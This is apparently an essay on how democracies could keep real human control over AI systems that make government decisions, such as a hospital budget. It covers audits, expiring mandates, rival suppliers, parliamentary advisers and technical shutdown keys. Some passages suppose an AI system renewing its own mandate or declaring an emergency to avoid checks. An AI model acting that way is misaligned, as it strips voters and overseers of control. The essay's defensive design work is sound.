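Auditors examine decisions after the system has made them, so they have more time than a minister with a January deadline. Their work also doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. If a welfare program makes a million decisions and gets 1 per cent wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

Auditors can find patterns that no single appeal would reveal. In an example from Engin and colleagues, people can contest a welfare program's decisions one by one, but over many cases the program disadvantages a particular group. A claimant who sees only her own file cannot notice this.

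Auditors may have access to a system and still not understand it. The international banking rules called Basel II required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. Engin and colleagues point out that regulators lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed, and that the consequences became visible only in the 2008 financial crisis.

A government could use a second AI system to check the first. Engin and colleagues object that this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a responsible person. Their objection concerns who answers for the decisions, but the second system might still find more errors than people would. A human auditor could then investigate those errors and take responsibility for the report.

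The hospital budget is harder to audit than welfare payments, because there is only one a year, so auditors cannot check a sample. Auditors may also lack the right to question its goals. British law bars the head of the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a department's policy objectives. An auditor under the same rule could confirm that the system had cut the average wait, but could not say that parliament should have cared more about the longest one. Auditors also cannot reverse a decision, so their work is pointless if parliament ignores their reports.

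### Representing the state

Walter Bagehot, in *The English Constitution* (1867), divided Britain's institutions into dignified parts, which win people's reverence, and efficient parts, which govern. Queen Victoria was the chief dignified part, and the cabinet was at the centre of the efficient ones. He said the monarch had three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. According to Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes*, the future George V copied them out in 1894, and Elizabeth II was still exercising them a century later in her weekly meetings with John Major.

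A human president could do similar work under an AI government, such as receiving ambassadors, opening hospitals and visiting families after a flood. Many people would want a person to do this, since condolences mean more from someone who could suffer a loss herself. The role is honest if everybody knows its limits. Germany and Ireland have largely ceremonial presidents, and few of their citizens think the president sets their taxes.

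The right to warn would be harder for her to use. Bagehot thought that a wise monarch could gain more experience over a long reign than almost any minister, and would remember how similar policies had failed. An AI system would have the advantage over the president, because it could draw on the records of every past budget while she had been in office for five years. A warning also works best on someone with something to lose. A prime minister who ignored the Queen would fear looking foolish if she proved right, but a program would not.

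The comparison fails mainly because the monarch lost power to a cabinet that depended on an elected House of Commons. Most adults in Bagehot's time could not yet vote, but those who could gained some power from the change, whereas voters would lose power if elected ministers lost theirs to an AI system. Nobody had elected Victoria, so having to approve whatever parliament passed didn't make anyone's vote count for less, as it would if a prime minister chosen through elections had equally little choice.

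Bagehot also thought it helpful that many people believed the Queen governed. The same mistake about elected ministers would do harm, because people would try to change decisions by replacing ministers who had not made them. They could replace several ministers before they thought to ask about the system.

### Voting, and machines that vote

Ordinary voters cannot judge most government decisions, and elections do not require them to. Elections let voters replace the people in charge. If algorithms make the decisions, voting keeps its value only if those people can replace or redirect the algorithms.

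Some writers hope to give each citizen a larger role through AI systems that vote on her behalf, as Pedro Domingos proposes. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed replacing politicians with one such agent for each citizen. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) develops a very similar plan for a return to direct democracy, in which each citizen would decide how much freedom to give her agent and when to vote herself.

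The case for these proxies starts with how little people can express on a ballot. Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, an essay based on his work with Collins, compares an election to a restaurant menu. A diner could describe exactly what she wants, but the kitchen has to offer everyone the same few dozen dishes. Similarly, a voter who agrees with one party about taxes and another about hospitals has to choose between them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from Schneier and Sanders's book, adds that people could vote on hundreds of questions with a proxy's help. Equal access to proxies might also help poorer citizens, who tend to vote less, and people whose views are always in the minority where they live.

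Hidalgo and two colleagues later tested a modest version with data on Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models predicted people's policy preferences more accurately than a simple rule that assumed people agreed with everything their side's candidate proposed, but beating that rule is a low standard for a machine that would cast binding votes.

Mistakes matter most when they favour the same side. Suppose 52 per cent of a million voters support a bill, and every proxy has a 10 per cent chance of voting against its owner's wishes. Most of the mistakes cancel out, and the bill passes with about 51.6 per cent. Now suppose that opponents' proxies make no mistakes, but 10 per cent of supporters' proxies misread a clause and vote no. The bill fails with 46.8 per cent, although the proxies have made only about half as many mistakes. If most citizens used models from two or three companies,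 such one-sided errors would be a serious risk.

Proxies would also weaken the secret ballot. An employer has little reason to buy or punish votes that he cannot verify, and a proxy's record of its votes would let him verify them. Lavi answers that armies and banks protect their digital secrets, and that people now share their political views freely. But the secret ballot also protects people who would never willingly share theirs.

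Schneier and Sanders themselves agree with Lechterman that people form their wishes partly by arguing with one another. Citizens who let their proxies argue for them would lose that experience, and might start to believe the proxy's account of what they think. Collins also objects that a platform that deals only with separate individuals leaves out democracy's role in bringing a community together.

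A proxy would put every citizen in a position like the hospital minister's. Software would draft a citizen's opinions and she could overrule it, but by the 300th bill of the year she would have neither the time nor the knowledge to do so. A proxy strengthens her role if it finds the three bills that would most affect her life, explains the choices and waits for her answer, but if it also answers for her, she has little left to do.

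Collins describes a more radical version in which citizens' AI representatives would write the laws themselves. Voters would no longer depend on whoever decides what appears on the ballot. Human legislators might stay on to sign the bills and veto bad ones, but they could easily lose real control over both tasks.

Lavi worries most about how such a system could begin. Somebody would need enough power to set it up and would then have to give that power away, but people who work hard to gain power usually want to keep it.

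### Decisions reserved for people

Since people can keep many of these roles in name only, a constitution might instead list decisions that no machine may make. Caputo draws on American administrative law to suggest that some areas should be non-delegable. Engin and colleagues call such decisions the "Non-Delegable Core" and include any that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need a moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance.

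For these decisions, Engin and colleagues require a person to take part in deciding, not just supervise from a distance or review the result afterwards. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues argue instead from accountability, because if a program makes the final decision, nobody at the end of the chain of delegation can bear responsibility for it. This argument would hold even if machines decided better than people.

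Engin and colleagues say that the core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate. This is their reply to the argument that people are responsible for what a program decides because they wrote its rules. They accept that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but they expect these strengths to increase the danger, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for anyone to justify overruling it.

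The four conditions cover many decisions. A speeding fine uses coercive power, so the state could not leave it to a camera and a computer, although few people would want an official to deliberate over every fine. The hospital budget also seems to belong in the core, because closing a maternity ward can have irreversible consequences and deciding whose wait counts for more needs moral judgement. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work. They also note that many small decisions can add up to harm that none does alone, as when a platform ranks or removes millions of posts and so narrows public debate. In such cases they ask for continuous monitoring instead of a person at every decision.

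The most serious objection is that human involvement may add nothing or even make decisions worse, as it did when the housing official reversed more correct decisions than wrong ones. Engin and colleagues would not count a reviewer who lacked the capacity or authority to contest a result. But a judge with full authority over bail could still make more mistakes than a program.

Green's proposal answers part of the objection. He would leave decisions that depend on individual discretion to people, and algorithms could assist them only if the algorithms were trustworthy and rigorous research showed that they help. A sufficiently trustworthy algorithm could make other decisions largely or entirely alone. Governments would then avoid relying on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, so the evidence that people do this poorly would be less of a problem. However, people who decide for themselves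 also make mistakes.

Those mistakes are easiest to justify when a decision affects who may govern, such as whether to hold an election, suspend the right to protest or renew an AI system's mandate. Voters who wrongly renew the mandate for five years can correct the mistake at the next vote, but they might never get the chance if the system could renew its own mandate. The case for reserving bail decisions for people is weaker. A defendant might reasonably prefer a program that made fewer mistakes than judges, and a human judge's accountability would not help her much if nobody has ever removed a judge for bad bail decisions.

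## What arrangements could keep human control real?

A constitution can allow only people to renew an AI system's mandate, but they can refuse to renew it only if somebody has maintained the ability to govern without the system. Maintaining that ability takes money and time. No democracy has yet tried to do so for a system with this much power, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as tax law, food stamps and aviation.

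### Mandates that expire

Taking power back requires a majority, parliamentary time and a politician willing to propose it. An expiry clause shifts that burden to the people who want the arrangement to continue. A 2009 Oregon law ends nearly all of the state's tax credits after six years unless legislators renew them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Can Set Effective Sunset Dates for Tax Incentives* (2020) advises that expiry dates work best when someone evaluates the policy before it expires. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests the same approach for government systems that make decisions about people, with an evaluation after perhaps three years and possible abolition if the results disappoint.

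An end date may not be enough, because the supplier could replace the model in the second year of a five-year mandate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that regulators also be able to suspend a system as soon as it changes beyond its approved scope. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that city contracts specify when the city may pause a system or return to an earlier version, and how the supplier will charge for audits and retraining. A government is in a much stronger position to negotiate these terms before it depends on the supplier.

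The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study of American states from 1963 to 2022 that one of the institute's researchers co-wrote. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, laws that set expiry dates for whole agencies brought the most consistent gains, though these varied widely between states. Where legislators renewed out of habit, the dates became "symbolic deadlines". The study was about government efficiency, so it is only indirect evidence about who has control.

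Britain's Parliament has to pass a new Act every five years to keep the law on military discipline in force. It always does, because otherwise commanders could not enforce orders. But ministers still have to bring the law back, and members use the occasion to amend it.

Expiry clauses can also make it easier to hand over power. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that statutes with such clauses are more likely to pass. A legislator with doubts about the hospital system might vote for it because the mandate lasts only five years, without asking who could take over when it expires.

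### A renewal vote with only one sensible answer

Suppose the hospital system has a mandate to divide the budget alone from 2027 to 2031. Parliament votes on renewal in June 2031, and hospitals need new figures in January 2032. By the time of the vote, hospitals treat *a* per cent fewer patients each year than they would if a good team of officials divided the budget. Over another five-year mandate, the total shortfall would be 5*a* per cent of a year's patients.

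Refusing to renew costs nothing if such a team is ready. Otherwise the ministry needs *t* years to build one, and in each of those years it has to use a makeshift division that loses *c* per cent of patients. Parliament does better by refusing only if

5*a* > *tc*.

| What the ministry still has | Years to build a team (*t*) | Yearly loss meanwhile (*c*) | Refusing is better if the system loses more than |
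|---|---|---|---|
| A team that drew up its own budget last year | 0 | None | 0% a year |
| Two statisticians | 1 | 5% | 1% a year |
| A crude formula | 2 | 10% | 4% a year |
| Nothing | 3 | 20% | 12% a year |

If the ministry has no alternative to the formula, members who care about patients should renew it even though it loses 3 per cent of those patients every year. This holds even if they all dislike the system, debate it for a week and are legally free to reject it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

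Monthly payments based on last year's budget would keep hospitals open while the ministry rebuilt its team, but they would also continue the division of funds that parliament had just rejected.

Members also need to know *a*, which nobody can estimate without a competing budget to compare with the system's. A ministry with no team to draft one therefore has no alternative and no evidence that it needs one.

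### Practice runs without the system

To stay in the table's top row, the ministry has to keep up a skill it hardly uses. Airlines have the same difficulty. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

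Doctors may lose skills too. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found that after they introduced an AI tool for some colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent. The study only compared the months before and after, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

The ministry could have a small team draw up the whole hospital budget every autumn, before any member sees the system's version. This would keep the team in practice and let parliament compare the two budgets. But a budget that never takes effect is an incomplete test, because nobody has to defend it to eight regions or make the payments. The team's version could instead take effect one year in five. If hospitals treated 1 per cent fewer patients under the team's budget than under the system's, the average reduction over the five years would be 0.2 per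 cent a year.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) uses the term "capacity dissolution" for the gradual loss of the ability to understand why decisions are made. This loss may never show up as a single bad decision. Preventing it requires some people who can build the systems, others who can interpret them, and affected people who can challenge them.

### Rival suppliers

A ministry that cannot manage without one company has to accept that company's prices and mistakes. It could pay a second company to divide the same budget among the regions every year. The two statisticians could then check the four regions where the two results differ most.

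Agreement between the systems would prove much less. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Language models from different companies also share errors. And if the ministry gave both systems the same incomplete files, neither would detect the shortage of nurses.

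The second company has little reason to do careful work if it can never win the contract, so the ministry might let it divide the money within two of the regions. The ministry would also have to own the cleaned-up records, since a rival cannot compete without them.

### Experts who answer to parliament

Most legislators could not interpret two competing budgets without help. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, complained that members had to take a great deal on faith, even though "we are not the rubber stamps of the administrative branch". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how such complaints led Congress to set up the office in 1972. The office produced about 750 studies and other papers, and executive departments had to give it the information it requested. Its budget reached $21.3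 million in 1995.

The office took most of a decade to earn a reputation for independence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it, but they learned to leave hiring to its director. In 1984 the office refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

Congress nevertheless withdrew its funding, and the office closed on 29 September 1995. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the underlying problem was that too few members of Congress used it. Any parliament that sets up such an office faces the same risk, because legislators who have never needed its advice will see closing it as an easy way to save money.

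According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, lobbyists, companies and outside groups now supply much of the missing advice. Congress's audit agency has done some of the work, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. On 29 October 2026, House members from both parties introduced a bill to revive the old office. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that the office would have to answer members' questions within 14 days and publish how many requests it had completed for each party, which addresses the old complaints about delay and bias. But the bill specifies no funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* puts the most recent funding request at 6 million dollars, less than a third of the office's 1995 budget even before adjusting for inflation.

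Other legislatures have kept their technology advisers. EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, has 23 members, and its German member is studying the risks of AI agents. It is hard to tell how often these bodies' reports change a vote. An office advising on the hospital system would at least need a legal right to the supplier's records, or it would know little more than the backbenchers it served.

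### Checks that slow approval

Niu's study of how rulers lose control to the people who handle their documents proposes four remedies. All four share a principle Niu calls "auditable friction": an institution should deliberately slow approval and leave a record that others can inspect.

One remedy is to attach to each draft a list of the documents the system used, those it found but rejected, and the passages it cut for length, with a standard reason for each exclusion. Reviewers could then check whether the system regularly drops certain kinds of evidence, such as evidence about staffing. The list might still have missed the nursing college's letter, which ranked 300th. If the system retrieved only the top 100 documents and chose 20, the letter would not appear even among the rejects. The ministry would therefore also need to list the kinds of sources from which the system had retrieved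 nothing.

To discourage automatic approval, Niu would add compulsory delays to important decisions and require officials to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down their reasons before they approve. Some experimental evidence supports this. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the program made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer. Participants liked these versions least, which suggests that busy officials would try to bypass such checks. A minister could also meet the requirement for written reasons by copying those from the previous year.

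Niu would also stop people from defining the measures of success by which they are judged. An American program that identified patients for extra care used the cost of their past treatment to estimate how ill they were. Because less money had been spent on black patients than on others with the same needs, the program gave them too little priority. The error came to light only when outside researchers examined the program in 2019. A hospital budget based on past spending could repeat this mistake. Niu wants an independent body that can block a system's release, and would look for evidence of its independence in releases it had delayed or stopped. But such a body may block a harmless system to prove that it is independent.

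Finally, Niu proposes that every draft come with a written case against it, and that officials record how they resolved the disagreement. This would protect people like Colleen Taylor, who warned her department about Robodebt, because objecting would be part of somebody's job. However, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person playing devil's advocate stimulates less original thinking than one who sincerely disagrees. A program that writes objections on request might have the same weakness.

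Niu infers these remedies from Chinese history and modern scandals, and the study's data do not test whether any of them work.

### Going back to the original files

An official who reviews a summary cannot see what its author left out. American states therefore re-examine a random sample of food stamp cases every month, using interviews and documents from the households themselves. The federal government used these reviews to estimate that wrong payments made up about 11 per cent of benefits in 2024. But the reviews are easy to corrupt. Federal auditors reported in 2015 that states had been hiding errors in their samples to avoid penalties, and the government could not publish a reliable national rate for that year or the next. Reviewers should therefore not work for the agency whose decisions they review.

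There is only one hospital budget a year, but auditors could audit a random selection of regions after the minister has approved it. They would rebuild each selected region's figure from the hospitals' own admission records, which might take 100 working days instead of the ten needed to check the ministry's data. If they audited two of the eight regions each year, any given region would have a 76 per cent chance of being examined at least once before the renewal vote. Auditing four a year would raise that chance to 97 per cent.

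Random checks can miss harm that is obvious to the person who suffers it, which is a reason to allow appeals. Abiri argues that people need a "credible second look" from an impartial reviewer who has access to the records, follows a published timetable and can correct the rule as well as the individual result. The tribunal rulings on Robodebt corrected individual debts but not the rule that produced them.

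Reviewers who can reverse decisions do use that power. In recent years, British tribunals have ruled for the claimant in roughly two thirds of the appeals they heard over a major disability benefit. But most people who are refused the benefit never reach a hearing, so appeals alone leave many errors uncorrected. An appeal panel for the hospital budget would also need money. If it could help the capital only by taking from the coast, every successful appeal would lead to another. A reserve of 1 per cent of the budget would give it 100 million euros to correct mistakes.

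People can appeal only if they know a system is involved. Abiri recommends a single public register with plain descriptions of each system and a log of changes. Canada's directive on automated decisions, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to publish an assessment of each system before using it. It also requires a person to make the final decision in the cases with the highest impact. The directive covers decisions about individuals and businesses, so it would probably not apply to a hospital budget.

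Britain made its algorithm register compulsory for central government departments in 2024. In November that year, *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since the announcement, though many entries have followed. A register would be most useful if each entry stated how much the department had delegated to the system. A ministry would then have to announce when its forecasting system started drafting, or when officials stopped changing the drafts. These transfers of power otherwise have no recorded date. Abiri warns that registers and review boards can become theatre if an organisation displays them without changing what it does.

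### Lessons from supervising expert agencies

Congress and the courts have spent decades supervising agencies that know more than they do. Caputo draws five lessons from American administrative law for the use of AI in governing AI, such as deciding when a company must test a new model for danger:

1. Legislatures can balance an agency's usefulness against the risk that it will pursue the wrong aims, without giving up either usefulness or control entirely.
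2. They should delegate for specific and limited purposes, and may keep some matters for themselves.
3. Rules of procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise.
4. Public comments improve decisions and make them more legitimate.
5. It is often sensible to rely on someone more competent.

A seat belt case that Caputo cites illustrates the third lesson. In 1981 the American road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it expected carmakers to mostly fit belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court rejected this decision in 1983 because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The judges did not need to be engineers to notice this omission. A judge could likewise notice that a hospital budget did not account for the shortage of nurses, provided she had a record of what the system considered.

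Limited mandates, complete records and public comments carry over fairly well to AI systems. Caputo suggests that research on models' inner workings could eventually give people better assurance about these systems than they have about human agencies.

The requirement to give true reasons carries over less well to AI systems. American courts reject justifications that an agency invents after making a decision. An official who invents one may have to defend it under oath, which a language model never will. Court rulings also affect agencies partly because officials dislike losing and prepare their next decision more carefully. A ruling against an AI system doesn't change how the system makes later decisions until somebody retrains the system or gives it new instructions.

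Repealing a law is normally enough to stop a human agency, because its staff, its bank and the police all obey the repeal. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that the power to correct or shut down an AI system must be guaranteed technically as well as by law. In the hospital case, the treasury could hold the only keys to the payment system, so that no division of the money could take effect until a person released the payments. Caputo describes the comparison between human agencies and AI as preliminary and accepts that much of administrative law does not fit AI.

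### Do the checks cost more than they are worth?

People delegate to a system because it is faster or better than they are, so every check on it reduces that advantage. Niu accepts that verification and dissent slow government down.

The checks look inexpensive relative to the hospital budget. Suppose the team that draws up its own version costs 1 million euros a year, the second supplier 5 million, and the auditors, appeals and parliamentary experts another 4 million. The total is 0.1 per cent of the 10 billion euro budget. If the system's division lets hospitals treat 1 per cent more patients than the officials' division would, the checks use up about a tenth of the gain. If the gain is only 0.1 per cent, they use up all of it, but parliament then has little reason to delegate.

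Delay is also manageable. If the draft were produced in October, the statisticians would have time to check every region, and the forecast would lack only two months of admissions data. An ambulance service that uses software to dispatch its vehicles cannot pause for even a minute, so it would have to rely on limits set in advance, reviews of sampled decisions afterwards and regular shifts in which people dispatch by hand. Epidemics are harder, because hospitals may need money moved within days while the system operates in conditions unlike those it learned from. Parliament could suspend the delays for 60 days at a time, as long as the system could not declare the emergency itself.

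The objection about quality is stronger, since reviewers can add as many errors as they remove. If the statisticians' corrections made the budget worse three years running, parliament should stop them from changing individual figures. It should still keep paying them, because they would also take over if parliament voted no. The budget they draw up themselves would also be the best evidence of whether the system lets hospitals treat 1 per cent more patients.
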